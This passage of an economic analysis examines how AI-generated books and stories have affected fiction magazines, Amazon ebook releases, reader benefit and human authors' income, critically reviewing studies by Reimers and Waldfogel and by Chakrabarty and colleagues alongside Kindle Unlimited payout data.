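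By autumn 2026 magazines were having the same trouble. In Apex Magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI*, editor Lesley Conner writes that several magazines and publishers had admitted within a few weeks to publishing an AI story or nearly doing so. *Apex* had published one in its previous issue. Dealing with it made her question, for the first time in 15 years as an editor, whether the work was worth doing.

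In December, The Martello Journal apologized in *We Got Hosed* (2026) for a piece that its editors now believe was AI-generated. After an anonymous tip, they ran it through two detectors, and both flagged it. The contributor denies using AI. The editors have left the piece up, partly because their guidelines had no rule against AI. They admit they may have overlooked its flaws because it agreed with their own views.

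### Lost income

Each AI story that a paying magazine publishes presumably takes a sale from a human writer. Beyond these isolated cases, there is no good evidence that the flood of submissions has reduced writers' income. None of these editors has compared what their magazine paid human authors before and after 2022. When Clarke published his figures, *Clarkesworld* had accepted three more stories from 2025 than from 2024, and some 2025 submissions were still undecided. Short fiction pays so little that a loss would be hard to find in a writer's total earnings. Burke has sold stories to both *Clarkesworld* and *Asimov's* and says she has never made close to the minimum wage from them.

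The effect of AI submissions would also be hard to isolate in magazines' accounts, because Amazon stopped selling Kindle magazine subscriptions in 2023. These had been a major source of income for about a dozen science fiction and fantasy magazines, including *Clarkesworld* and *Asimov's*. Clarke reported that Amazon's replacement paid half as much or less, and that *Fantasy Magazine* was closing as a result.

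## How many AI-made ebooks are there, and what are they worth to readers?

Amazon has no editor like Neil Clarke reading each submission, so AI-made books reach readers directly. Reimers and Waldfogel, economists at Cornell University and the University of Minnesota, have made the most thorough attempt to count these books and estimate their value to readers. When they revised their January 2026 paper in May, they tested books for AI text for the first time, and their estimate of the benefit to readers fell sharply.

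### Counting ten million ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new books by using Amazon's advanced search page to find English-language ebooks by category and month of publication, covering 30 categories from 2020 to 2025. The results page shows an exact total below 1,000, but Amazon rounds the largest totals to the nearest 10,000. For the seven largest categories, they therefore added up the counts for 148 subcategories.

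They then picked ten random pages of results, or 160 books, for each category and month. This gave them a sample of 331,360 books, which they weighted to represent the roughly 10 million released over the six years. They ran previews of 48,193 of these through the Pangram detector. They also collected a "census" of all 479,650 ebooks released from 2008 to 2025 in eight small subcategories, including romantasy, women sleuths and US travel, to follow authors from one book to the next.

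Releases held at roughly 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The share with detected AI text was close to zero before 2023. It reached 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and it went above 60 percent during 2025. Those are high points, and the figures for whole years are lower. In this table, the last two columns follow from the first two:

| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | AI books | Other books |
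|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0% | near 0 | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 0.41 million | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 0.62 million | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.62 million | 1.45 million |

Annual ebook releases rose 2.4-fold, and monthly releases tripled at their peak. About 2.6 million AI-made ebooks appeared in three years, and such books account for about nine-tenths of the growth in annual releases between 2022 and 2025.

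Growth varied widely by category. Travel had 9.1 times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022. Sports and outdoors grew 6.9-fold, self-help 5.3-fold and computers 4.5-fold, while literature and fiction grew only 1.3-fold and education shrank slightly. According to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill, quoted by FlowingData (2026), the two economists had expected romance to attract the most AI writing because it sells well, but they found more of it in nonfiction.

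Romance releases grew 3.1-fold, yet romance had the fourth-lowest AI share of the 30 categories. Business books had the third-highest AI share, but their releases grew only 1.6-fold. Some AI business books probably replaced books that people would otherwise have written themselves, and some of the growth in romance may be human work or AI text that the detector missed. The growth figures compare single months while the AI shares cover three years, so a late surge of AI romance could also explain part of the mismatch. The number of extra books therefore closely matches the number of AI books overall, but the two differ more within some categories.

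Some of the new authors publish very large numbers of books. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that Amazon lets a self-publishing author upload three titles a day, which allows 1,095 a year. In the census, the tenth most prolific author released about 20 books a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who had first published in 2024 or 2025 and had at least 50 books in those eight subcategories. One had 456 books with 37 reader ratings in total, and the other 35 authors' books had no ratings.

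These 36 authors published thousands of AI books, and hardly anyone noticed. Their record doesn't support the hopeful view that the podcast Justified Posteriors, in *The Economics of Book Slop*, describes as "shots on goal", in which AI books may be poor on average but are so easy to make that some will succeed. However, these authors are an extreme group, and most AI books come from people who publish far fewer.

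### Amazon's objection and the other counts

Amazon told Hill that its internal metrics did not show this level of growth, but it would not share its figures, so outsiders can only consider how the search counts might be wrong.

The searches find only books that Amazon still lists. If many older books have disappeared, the counts for past years are too low and growth looks larger than it was. Adding up categories would also count a book twice if it appeared in two of them. Amazon's search totals are sometimes unreliable too. Reimers and Waldfogel left May 2024 out of their monthly chart because many categories returned oddly large numbers.

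These problems could inflate the growth somewhat, but they probably can't explain most of it. Disappearing books should also make 2020 look small compared with 2022, but the gap between those years is far smaller than the gap between 2022 and 2025. The detector provides a partly separate check that doesn't use the search page's counts. If human authors had kept publishing at the same rate, an AI share of 53 percent would mean that total releases had grown 2.1-fold.

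Some of the growth might have happened anyway, because monthly releases were already rising before ChatGPT. They rose from between 80,000 and 100,000 in 2020 and early 2021 to about 120,000 by late 2022, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), NBER's summary of the study it circulated.

Counts of ISBNs look very different at first. The Bowker series that Reimers and Waldfogel cite fell in 2024. A broader Bowker series in Publishers Weekly (2026) also dipped that year, from 3.20 million to 3.15 million, but then jumped to 4.17 million in 2025. Setting the annual changes side by side makes the disagreement smaller:

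| Change in new titles | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ebooks | +37% | +5% | +67% |
| Self-published ISBNs | +7% | −3% | +39% |
| Traditionally published ISBNs | −4% | +7% | +7% |

The number of self-published books grew little or not at all in 2024 and surged in 2025, whether measured by Amazon ebooks or by ISBNs. (Amazon's growth in 2024 would be about 14 percent if the annual total also leaves out May.) The two measures differ mainly on 2023 and on the increase since 2022, which is 139 percent for Amazon ebooks and 44 percent for self-published ISBNs.

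The two counts also measure different things. Bowker misses ebooks without an ISBN, which Amazon doesn't require, as Holloway notes in *News Summary*. But a book published as a hardcover, paperback and ebook needs three ISBNs. Bowker's Andrew Kovacs thinks this is one reason for the jump in 2025, along with new tools that help authors write, publish and market their books. Travel was among the five largest self-published genres that year, with 246,615 titles, which fits the boom in travel ebooks on Amazon.

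Copyright registrations don't show a flood, but they may miss many AI-made ebooks. The US Copyright Office registered 152,000 literary works in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024, with annual totals between 129,000 and 189,000 in the intervening years. Self-publishing authors often don't register their books, and the Office protects AI output only where a person determined enough of the expression, so somebody who generated a travel guide from a prompt would have little to register. The series also stops before 2025, when the largest increase took place.

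Rogelberg reports that the detection company Originality.AI flagged 1,272 of just over 2,000 recent religion titles on Amazon, or 63 percent, as AI-made. That is a little above the average for all books in 2025, but the company used its own detector.

### Ratings in place of sales

Amazon doesn't publish sales for individual books either, so Reimers and Waldfogel use the number of ratings a book has received as a measure of how many people read it. A one-star rating adds as much "usage" as a five-star one.

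They checked this measure against estimated ebook sales from 2017 to 2022. The correlation between ratings and sales (both in logarithms) was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months. That is strong enough for comparing thousands of books, but too weak for judging a single book reliably. The correlation was also measured only in the years before AI books.

Differences in the number of ratings overstate differences in sales. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that copies sold are about 31 × ratings^0.667. A book with 10 ratings would have sold about 146 copies, and one with 100 ratings about 680, which is less than five times as many. Some of these "sales" are loans through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that costs $12 a month and includes about half the books in their sample.

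Older books have also had more time to collect ratings. To compare books of different ages, the economists recorded the number of ratings on February 6 and April 5, 2026, and measured how quickly it grew for books of each age. They used those growth rates to project how many ratings every book would have six years after release. For example, if ratings typically quadruple between six months and six years after release, a six-month-old book with 25 ratings counts as having 100.

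A book without any ratings gets a small expected number of ratings based on its age. If 5 percent of unrated books of a certain age gain ratings between the two dates, and those books gain two each on average, every unrated book of that age counts as having 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 ratings.

No AI book was close to six years old in April 2026, so the later part of the projection has to be based on books written before ChatGPT. An AI-written guide to this year's software might stop selling much sooner than a novel from 2020, and the projection would then overstate its eventual popularity.

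### How much less readers use AI books

Books with detected AI text had 61 percent fewer projected ratings than other books in the same category and month. The economists used logarithms, which limit the influence of a few bestsellers, so the figure describes typical books. Based on the relationship between ratings and sales in January, that difference would mean about 47 percent fewer copies sold.

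The simple averages are much further apart, at about 6 ratings for AI books and more than 80 for human-written books. That comparison is unfair to AI books because the human-written group includes books from 2020 to 2022, which have had years longer to collect ratings.

Reimers and Waldfogel also looked at Amazon's sales ranks, where a higher number means fewer sales, because readers of AI books might be less likely to leave ratings. Among books with a rank, AI books' rank numbers were about 35 percent higher than other books'. Many books had sold too little recently to have a rank. When the economists assumed that these would rank below all the others, AI books' rank numbers were more than twice as high as other books'. Readers also rated AI books 0.2 stars out of five lower than other books in the same category and month.

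Much of the usage gap comes from who uses AI. In the census, authors who first published after 2022 had AI text in more than 40 percent of their books, compared with about 10 percent for authors who had published before. Among those earlier authors, those whose books had been least popular used AI most. Inexperienced authors' books would probably have found few readers even without AI.

To separate the author from the tool, Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI books with other books by the same author. The gap shrinks a great deal:

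| Year of release | AI books compared with all other books | AI books compared with the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer ratings | 35% fewer |
| 2024 | 84% fewer ratings | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer ratings | 29% fewer |

If an author's books written without AI would get 100 ratings each, an AI book by the same author would get about 71 in 2025. Differences between authors account for 60 to 65 percent of the total gap. The gap that remains between books by the same author, 29 to 35 percent, doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because authors might use AI for the projects they care about least. The economists also left out established authors with more than ten books, a group that probably includes some of the heaviest AI users.

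The gap in the first column clearly narrowed. In the second column, the change from 35 to 29 percent is well within the margin of error. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing to better AI models, which is plausible given how quickly the models have improved, but their data can't establish it. The data more strongly support the idea that more capable authors have started using AI.

### Worse on average, better at number 500

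As in the earlier example of 200,000 books and a million, a flood can lower quality at every percentile and still improve the books further down the list. Counting human and AI books separately makes it clearer why the very top may not change. In a hypothetical category, people write 2,000 books a month, and then 4,000 AI books arrive that are mostly unpopular:

| Ratings a book receives | Human books | AI books | All books |
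|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 or more | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| 10 or more | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Any number | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The top tenth used to be 200 books, each with at least 1,000 ratings. It is now 600 books, and the lowest-ranked has fewer than 1,000 ratings.

The 500th-best book has improved. It used to have exactly 100 ratings, and now 700 books have at least that many, so the 500th must have more. The 200th-best book is as good as it was, because no AI book was popular enough to enter the top 200.

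Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern in the real data. They looked at changes over time, compared the fastest-growing categories with the rest (a difference-in-differences approach), and related usage to the number of releases in each category and month. When releases doubled, the typical book had about 35 percent fewer ratings, but a book at a given rank below 600th had more than twice as many as a book at that rank otherwise would. They found no detectable change for the top 200 books in each category and month.

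Some of this improvement is simple arithmetic, because adding books to a list cannot make the 500th-best book worse unless the books already there lose readers. The size of the improvement and where it stopped are more informative. The top 200 is also larger than it sounds, because 200 books in each of 30 categories every month comes to 72,000 a year.

The improvement is among fairly obscure books. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the median book ranked around 100th in its category and month would sell 686 copies in five years, and the median book ranked around 1,000th would sell 57. AI has therefore mostly added choices for readers who look well beyond the bestsellers, such as those who want a book on an unusual subject or have already read the popular ones.

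More AI books reached higher levels of usage in 2025 than in either earlier year. The results for the top 200 cover 2020 to 2025 together, so they could miss a recent change.

### From ratings to a benefit for readers

Reimers and Waldfogel use these ratings to estimate consumer surplus with a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products. In their model, each reader picks one of the year's new ebooks or none.

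The first step is to infer each book's appeal from how many people chose it:

δⱼ = ln(sⱼ) − ln(s₀) − σ ln(sⱼ / (1 − s₀))

Here δⱼ is the appeal of book j. Its market share, sⱼ, is its projected ratings divided by the size of the potential market, which the economists set at ten purchases a year for every person in the United States, and s₀ is the share of those potential purchases that don't happen. The parameter σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar new ebooks seem to readers. If σ is close to 1, the books are almost interchangeable and one more adds very little. If it is close to 0, a reader who can't get one book is hardly more likely to choose another new ebook.

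The second step combines the appeal of all the books into a total, to which consumer surplus is proportional:

ln[1 + (Σ e^(δⱼ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

The sum, Σ, covers every available book. Popular books add a lot to it, and unread books add almost nothing. The economists calculate the sum for all of a year's new ebooks, then recalculate it without the books in which AI text was detected. The difference is the estimated benefit of AI books.

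With σ at 0.443, a value from their own earlier research, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. The results are quite sensitive to σ:

| Year | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.443 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.2% |

The calculation is simpler than it looks. Because projected ratings are few compared with a potential market of more than three billion purchases, the formulas reduce almost exactly to

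gain = 1 / (1 − a)^(1−σ) − 1

where a is AI books' share of all projected ratings. Working backwards from the 2025 gain gives a share of about 11.8 percent, since 1 / 0.882^0.557 is 1.072. The same share also reproduces the results for the other two values of σ. AI books therefore made up 53 percent of new ebooks in 2025 but only about 12 percent of projected usage. In 2023 they had less than 1 percent of usage, and in 2024 nearly 6 percent.

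If AI books go out of date faster than the projection assumes, their share of usage is below 12 percent and the gain to readers is smaller. If ratings exaggerate differences in sales, as the January relationship suggests, AI books' share of actual sales may be higher. Lower prices also account for some of AI books' appeal. Those in the sample cost about $8 on average, and the others about $16.

The 7.2 percent gain also applies only to the value of ebooks released that year. Readers can also choose from millions of older books, so the gain as a share of everything they get from reading would be much smaller. The economists don't give a dollar amount because they had no estimate of how strongly price affects readers' choices.

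### Why the January estimate was so much higher

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel reported that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by "a quarter to a half". They had not yet tested any books for AI text, so they compared all books from 2020 to 2022 with those from 2023 to 2025. If the number of books had not grown, the later books' lower average quality would have reduced consumer surplus by 13 percent. With the actual increase, from 3.6 million to 6.7 million, surplus rose by 21 percent.

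The higher figures came from simulations. Doubling the number of books raised surplus by 24 percent, and tripling it raised surplus by 53 percent. The economists created the extra books by drawing at random from everything released between 2023 and 2025. But about 60 percent of those books, including most of the popular ones, had no detected AI text. The economists therefore attributed to AI the gains from extra human-written bestsellers as well as those from extra AI travel guides.

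The May version removed only the books with detected AI text from each year's actual releases, which is a much better way to isolate AI's contribution. Unlike the January method, it depends on the detector, but detection errors would have to be very large to close a gap of this size. The May estimate could still be too low because it leaves out AI's help with research or editing when the words in the preview are the author's own.

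NBER's summary gives a gain of roughly 5 percent for the actual increase in books and 10 percent for a tripling, compared with 21 and 53 percent in the January version. NBER's figures match neither version, so they may come from a draft in between.

### What the seven percent leaves out

A sale shows that the buyer expected a book to be worth the price, not that they found it worth reading. For example, an AI-made biography of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk appeared in February 2025 and became an Amazon bestseller after he was killed that September. It probably sold thousands of copies, according to an article by Hill quoted in Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand*. Dozens of reviewers condemned it, one calling it "a scam", and Amazon took it down.

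A book like this would count as a success in the calculation while it remained on sale, because each angry reviewer adds a rating, each rating counts as usage, and more usage means more consumer surplus. Hill also found a $27 biography of herself. NextDraft's *Expanding the Bio Sphere* quotes her complaint that the book describes her elaborate coffee-making ritual at length, when her husband makes the coffee. Anyone who bought it to learn about her was worse off.

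It isn't clear how common such purchases are. AI books average 4.2 stars, which suggests that most people who rate them don't feel cheated, though many readers never leave a rating. Reimers and Waldfogel told Hill that, as economists, they cared less about literary quality or customer satisfaction than about revenue growth and market expansion. In the study, they also distinguish commercial success from cultural importance. Their results show little sign of AI masterpieces so far, but they weren't looking for any, and a very good book can have few readers.

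A more serious omission is the effort of searching for books. The formula assumes readers can see every book and know how much each one appeals to them. An extra book, however bad, can then only add to consumer surplus, because readers can ignore it without effort. The result was therefore bound to be positive, and the data affected only its size.

Readers have to look through search results, and 1.6 million AI books in a year could make that slower. If the extra searching took away more than about 7 percent of the benefit readers get from new ebooks, they would be worse off overall. Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that star ratings may help readers choose from the larger selection. Ratings should help with books that have plenty of them, but many new books have none.

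Consumer surplus measures only the benefit to readers, so it leaves out any income that human authors lose. Established authors did not publish less after AI books arrived, but the number of books they published does not show what each one earned. The model implies some loss. With σ at 0.443, if the AI books of 2025 had not existed, about 43 percent of their sales would have gone to other new ebooks, and the rest would not have happened. Human-written books would then have sold nearly 6 percent more copies. This figure depends on the assumed value of σ, and Reimers and Waldfogel did not measure any such loss.

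## Do human authors earn less as AI-made ebooks multiply?

Measuring whether authors have lost income requires sales records, which Amazon keeps private. Chakrabarty and colleagues got sales data from one of the "Big Five" publishers, which tracks daily sales, prices and sales ranks for about 500,000 Amazon titles. Those titles make up roughly 95 percent of the ebooks sold each day. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, scanned each book's full text for AI-generated writing and followed its sales until June 29, 2026. The final sample has 14,419 novels in eight genres, and about 60 percent of them are romance.

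The sample leaves out books that almost nobody bought, because the researchers dropped any title whose Amazon sales rank never got better than 1.5 million. All but 34 of the remaining novels sold at least one copy around their release. The sampled books have some chance of finding readers, unlike the thousands of unread AI titles that the most prolific new authors upload.

### How well the AI novels sell

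Chakrabarty and colleagues sorted the novels by how much of the text the detector flagged. Novels with more than 25 percent AI text ("AI-heavy" novels, for short) sell less than their numbers would suggest:

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

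On average, an AI-heavy novel brought in about half as much as one with no AI text. But AI-heavy novels' share of sales rose from 0.2 percent in early 2023 to 20.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. They make up 10.7 percent of the best-selling 1 percent of the sample, and the most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year, for which readers paid $642,644.

The sample excludes books from before 2023, which readers also buy, so AI-heavy novels probably make up well below 20 percent of all self-published fiction sales.

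The study also reports that AI-heavy novels made up about 31 percent of new entrants to the "Top 25" in each genre by 2026, up from 3 percent in mid-2023. The "Top 25" is the 25 best-ranked novels in the sample, not Amazon's bestseller list, and 30 percent of all the sampled novels appeared in it at some point. The share of no-AI novels in the Top 25 that stayed there from one quarter to the next fell from about 44 percent in mid-2023 to 28 percent a year later, but recovered to 62 percent by mid-2026, so human-written novels did not lose their places at an ever faster rate.

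### A panel that starts almost empty

The study's most quoted result is that 19.2 times as many novels were selling in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but together they brought in only 8.9 times as much revenue. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for an MIT research group, Krass repeats a similar contrast between a 38-fold increase in released books and a 7-fold increase in sales. Holloway misreads the 19.2-fold increase as "almost 20 percent" in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*.

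These growth rates cover only books released since January 2023, not the whole ebook market. The panel's first quarter therefore has about 376 new novels and none of the older ones that people were also buying. Each later quarter adds new books, while the earlier ones stay on sale. Most books sell best when they are new, so revenue per book falls as the panel ages, with or without AI.

As an illustration, suppose that authors release 100 books every quarter and that each book earns $10 in its first quarter and $2 in every later one. Nobody uses AI, and nothing about the market changes. By the 13th quarter, 1,300 books are selling, 13 times as many as at the start. Revenue is 100 × $10 + 1,200 × $2 = $3,400, which is only 3.4 times the original $1,000. The result depends on how quickly sales fade:

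| | Growth in selling books | Growth in revenue | Revenue per selling book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, $2 in each later quarter | 13-fold | 3.4-fold | down 74% |
| Illustration, $5 in each later quarter | 13-fold | 7-fold | down 46% |
| Actual panel | 19.2-fold | 8.9-fold | down 54% |

The actual fall lies between the two hypothetical ones, so it could have happened without any dilution. The number of selling books grew faster than in the illustration because the sample has more novels from later quarters. But the difference between 19.2 and 8.9 is not evidence that human authors lost anything.

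### The first 90 days

A second comparison in the study avoids this problem. For each novel, Chakrabarty and colleagues added up revenue over its *launch window*, which covers pre-orders and days 0 to 90 after release. They then averaged the totals by year of release. In the illustration above, every book earns $10 in its first quarter regardless of when it comes out, so this average would stay flat. In the real data it didn't:

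| Year of release | No AI text | Up to 25% AI text | Over 25% AI text | All books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23,877 | $16,911 | $5,776 | $20,134 |
| 2024 | $24,316 | $20,182 | $11,135 | $22,076 |
| 2025 | $19,739 | $19,218 | $11,576 | $17,312 |
| 2026 (January to March) | $15,524 | $11,590 | $11,487 | $13,176 |

These amounts are what readers spent, before Amazon takes its share. Novels with no AI text earned 17 percent less in 2025 than in 2023. The 2026 figures are even lower, but they cover only three months of releases, which may not be comparable with full years.

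Revenue rose slightly in 2024, and the whole decline came after that. This timing fits dilution quite well, because Reimers and Waldfogel's count of new ebooks barely grew in 2024 and then jumped by 67 percent in 2025. It would also fit any other problem that hit self-published fiction in 2025. Revenue rose for all three groups in 2024, which suggests that changes in demand can move the whole market.

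The panel also has no data from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether revenue per book was already falling. US tax data show that average earnings of self-employed creative workers fell between 1997 and 2016, so an earlier decline is plausible.

The losses came from selling fewer copies. Average sales of novels with no AI text fell 27 percent, from 5,282 copies each in 2023 to 3,844 in 2025, while revenue per copy rose from $4.52 to $5.14. The researchers conclude that demand fell and that there was no price war. However, higher prices also deter some buyers, so they may explain part of the drop.

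The measure may somewhat understate the decline because the panel starts on January 1, 2023. A novel released that month has at most a few weeks of recorded pre-orders, whereas a later one can have a full year, and this makes 2023 look worse than it was.

The typical novel lost much less than the average suggests. Median launch revenue for novels with no AI text fell 4.6 percent, from $6,640 to $6,334. The average still falls 16 percent when the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end are capped, so a few missing blockbusters in 2025 don't fully explain its decline. The decline seems to be concentrated among novels that sell well above the median, so dilution, if that is the cause, has not reduced everyone's revenue by a similar share.

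### Who is in the average?

The growing share of low-earning, AI-heavy novels could account for nearly all of the fall in average revenue across all books. These novels rose from 12.5 percent of selling books in the 2023 group to 28.6 percent in the 2025 group. If AI-heavy novels and other books had each kept their 2023 average revenue and only their shares had changed, the overall average would have fallen by $2,688. It actually fell by $2,822.

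However, if the averages had changed but the mix had not, the fall would have been $1,527. The two amounts add up to more than the actual fall because AI-heavy novels' average revenue doubled while they became more common. The share of the decline due to the change in mix therefore depends on which year's averages one uses.

Chakrabarty and colleagues rely on the novels with no AI text, whose average fell even when considered separately. This rules out an effect from the changing shares of novels with and without AI text, but the mix of books within the no-AI group may also have changed, because its 2025 novels are different books by partly different authors.

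Suppose four authors earn $40,000, $20,000, $20,000 and $20,000 per book, an average of $25,000. If the top earner starts using AI, that author's books leave the no-AI group, and the group's average falls by a fifth to $20,000, even though no author earns less.

Successful authors may have started using AI text in their novels. Between 2023 and 2025, average revenue rose by 14 percent for novels with light AI text and doubled for AI-heavy ones, which is consistent with such a shift, but better AI models could also explain the rise. The light group also includes human-written novels wrongly flagged as containing AI text, which adds to the uncertainty.

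Combining those two groups partly solves the problem. Based on the study's figures, their average revenue fell from about $22,200 to $19,600, or 12 percent. The combined average still leaves out authors who moved into the AI-heavy group. The best test would follow the same authors' revenue from year to year, which the study does not do for authors who never used AI.

AI novels that the detector missed could also lower the no-AI average. The researchers calculate that, to explain the whole decline, missed novels would have to make up 34 percent of the 2025 no-AI group if they earned as much as the AI-heavy novels that the detector caught, or 17 percent if they earned nothing. The actual share is probably well short of that, because an AI-written novel gets into this group only if it escapes detection from beginning to end.

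### Where the losses fell

Revenue per no-AI novel fell in seven of the eight genres, but by very different amounts. This table puts those changes next to the share of Top-25 places that AI-heavy novels held in early 2026:

| Genre | AI-heavy share of Top-25 places, January to March 2026 | Change in launch revenue per no-AI novel, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystery, thriller and crime | 33.5% | −37% |
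| Crime and suspense romance | 24.3% | −35% |
| General and contemporary fiction | 21.8% | −38% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | 20.3% | −36% |
| General romance | 15.7% | −8% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | 15.7% | −4% |
| Sports romance | 12.6% | −19% |
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | 5.8% | +35% |

In the four genres where AI-heavy novels hold more than a fifth of the top places, no-AI novels lost between 35 and 38 percent of their revenue. In the other four, the change ranged from a 19 percent loss to a 35 percent gain. This difference is the study's best evidence for dilution. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump would have hit fantasy and horror too, and a slump alone can't explain the pattern.

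Other explanations are possible. Readers' tastes may have shifted from crime to fantasy for reasons unrelated to AI. If the most successful mystery writers were quicker to adopt AI than fantasy writers, their books would raise the figures in the first column and lower those in the second, even if no one lost money. The averages within a genre are also quite unstable. In sports romance, revenue fell by 50 percent for all novels but by 19 percent for those with no AI text, probably because a few hits can strongly affect the average among 836 titles.

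Fantasy may soon provide a test of whether dilution explains the table. AI-heavy novels' share of the genre's top places jumped to 21.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, although that quarter was incomplete and its figures are noisy. If dilution is the explanation, revenue per human-written fantasy novel should now start to fall.

Another comparison in the study is weaker evidence of lost sales than it appears. The researchers grouped genres and months by the share of new releases that were AI-heavy. Between the lowest and highest groups, AI-heavy novels' share of releases rises by 24 percentage points, from 0.4 to 24.7 percent, while no-AI novels' share of top places falls by 25 points, from 88 to 63 percent. A group that makes up less of the market will usually hold fewer of its top places, even if none of its authors sells fewer books.

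### The authors behind the AI novels

Some authors who use AI publish hundreds of books. Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon and tries to add ten a week, though some of the books have never sold a copy. "Coral Hart" reportedly sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels, an average of roughly 250 each.

The money in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample went mostly to authors with fewer, better-selling books. The 466 author names they studied earned $25.5 million from AI-heavy novels in the year after first publishing one. The top 15 names earned $8.8 million of that from 87 books, and the highest earner made $1.7 million from eight. The book counts include only sampled titles, so these authors may have published others. The figures also count pen names separately, so one person could be behind several names.

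AI did not make the typical adopter much more productive. Of 824 author names that published an AI-heavy novel, only 38 percent published faster afterward. The study emphasizes the 385 that released more AI-heavy novels, of which 75 percent sped up. But that group excludes anyone who stopped publishing, and an author with no earlier books counts as speeding up after publishing a second one. Among the 374 names with at least one earlier book in the sample, average output hardly changed, from 0.314 books a month to 0.308. More of the added AI books therefore seem to come from new names than from established authors working faster.

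The researchers also tested whether successful AI novels borrow from existing books. They searched for "rare expressions" of at least five words that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. They then measured how much of each novel such expressions cover:

| Books | Share of text covered by rare expressions |
|---|---|
| 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels | 45.0% |
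| 50 top-earning novels with no AI text | 37.7% |
| 200 top-earning AI-heavy novels | 41.6% |
| 200 top-earning novels with no AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 winners of or nominees for literary prizes | 19.1% |

Among the top 200 AI-heavy novels, coverage rose by 7.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in revenue. Among novels with no AI text, it rose by 1.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two trends fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

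A gap of four to seven points is fairly small when human genre writers already reach 37 percent. Most of the overlap probably comes from the stock phrases of genre fiction, which would also explain why prize-winning novels have so much less. The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't identify copying from any particular book, but it suggests that AI-heavy bestsellers are close in style to existing genre fiction. Books that resemble one another are more likely to compete for the same readers. That makes dilution more plausible, but the overlap doesn't show whether human authors lost sales.

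### Kindle Unlimited's shared fund

Many self-published authors earn much of their income from Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription. McNeal (2026), in *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*, reports that Amazon renamed it Kindle Plus in October 2026 but kept the rules and price. Subscribers don't pay for individual books. Instead, Amazon announces the size of a fund each month and divides it among authors by pages read, as *Earn more with us* explains. Authors are paid only the first time a subscriber reads or listens to a given page, according to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*.

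The rate per page is roughly the fund divided by the pages read. With a fund of $50 million and 12 billion pages read, authors would get about 0.42 cents a page, or $1.25 when someone finishes a 300-page novel. If AI books added 3 billion pages of reading and the fund stayed the same, the rate would drop to 0.33 cents, and human authors would lose a fifth of their pay even if people read their books as much as before.

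That has not happened so far. Written Word Media's *KDP Global Fund Payouts* lists the monthly fund and estimates the US rate from authors' royalty reports. Here are the averages for the first half of each year, since the rate varies with the season:

| January to June | Average monthly fund | Average US rate per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $41.9 million | 0.446 cents |
| 2023 | $46.4 million | 0.416 cents |
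| 2024 | $51.8 million | 0.424 cents |
| 2025 | $56.7 million | 0.428 cents |

The rate fell by 7 percent between 2022 and 2023, when there were still few AI books, and then rose slightly as they multiplied. The fund reached $67.0 million in June 2026, according to Amazon. The only rate available for that year is a rounded figure of about 0.45 cents from Best Writing's guide for authors, *KDP Royalties Explained*, but it suggests that the rate has not collapsed.

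The steady page rate is evidence against the idea that AI-made ebooks dilute authors' earnings by lowering that rate. But Amazon sets the size of the fund, and Written Word Media argues that Amazon enlarges it to keep the rate steady as people read more. If so, the steady rate mainly shows that Amazon has been willing to pay for the extra pages.

Authors can also lose income while the per-page rate holds steady, if their readers switch to AI novels. At 0.43 cents per page, an author with 100,000 pages read in a month earns $430. If a tenth of that reading goes to AI books, the author earns $387, even though the fund and the rate haven't changed.

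The fund's growth puts some limit on the total loss. It paid out $340 million in the first half of 2025, up from $251 million in the first half of 2022. Even if AI books had taken a fifth of the 2025 money, the other books would have received $272 million, 8 percent more than all books received three years earlier. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and more human authors may now be sharing the money, so individual authors could still be worse off.

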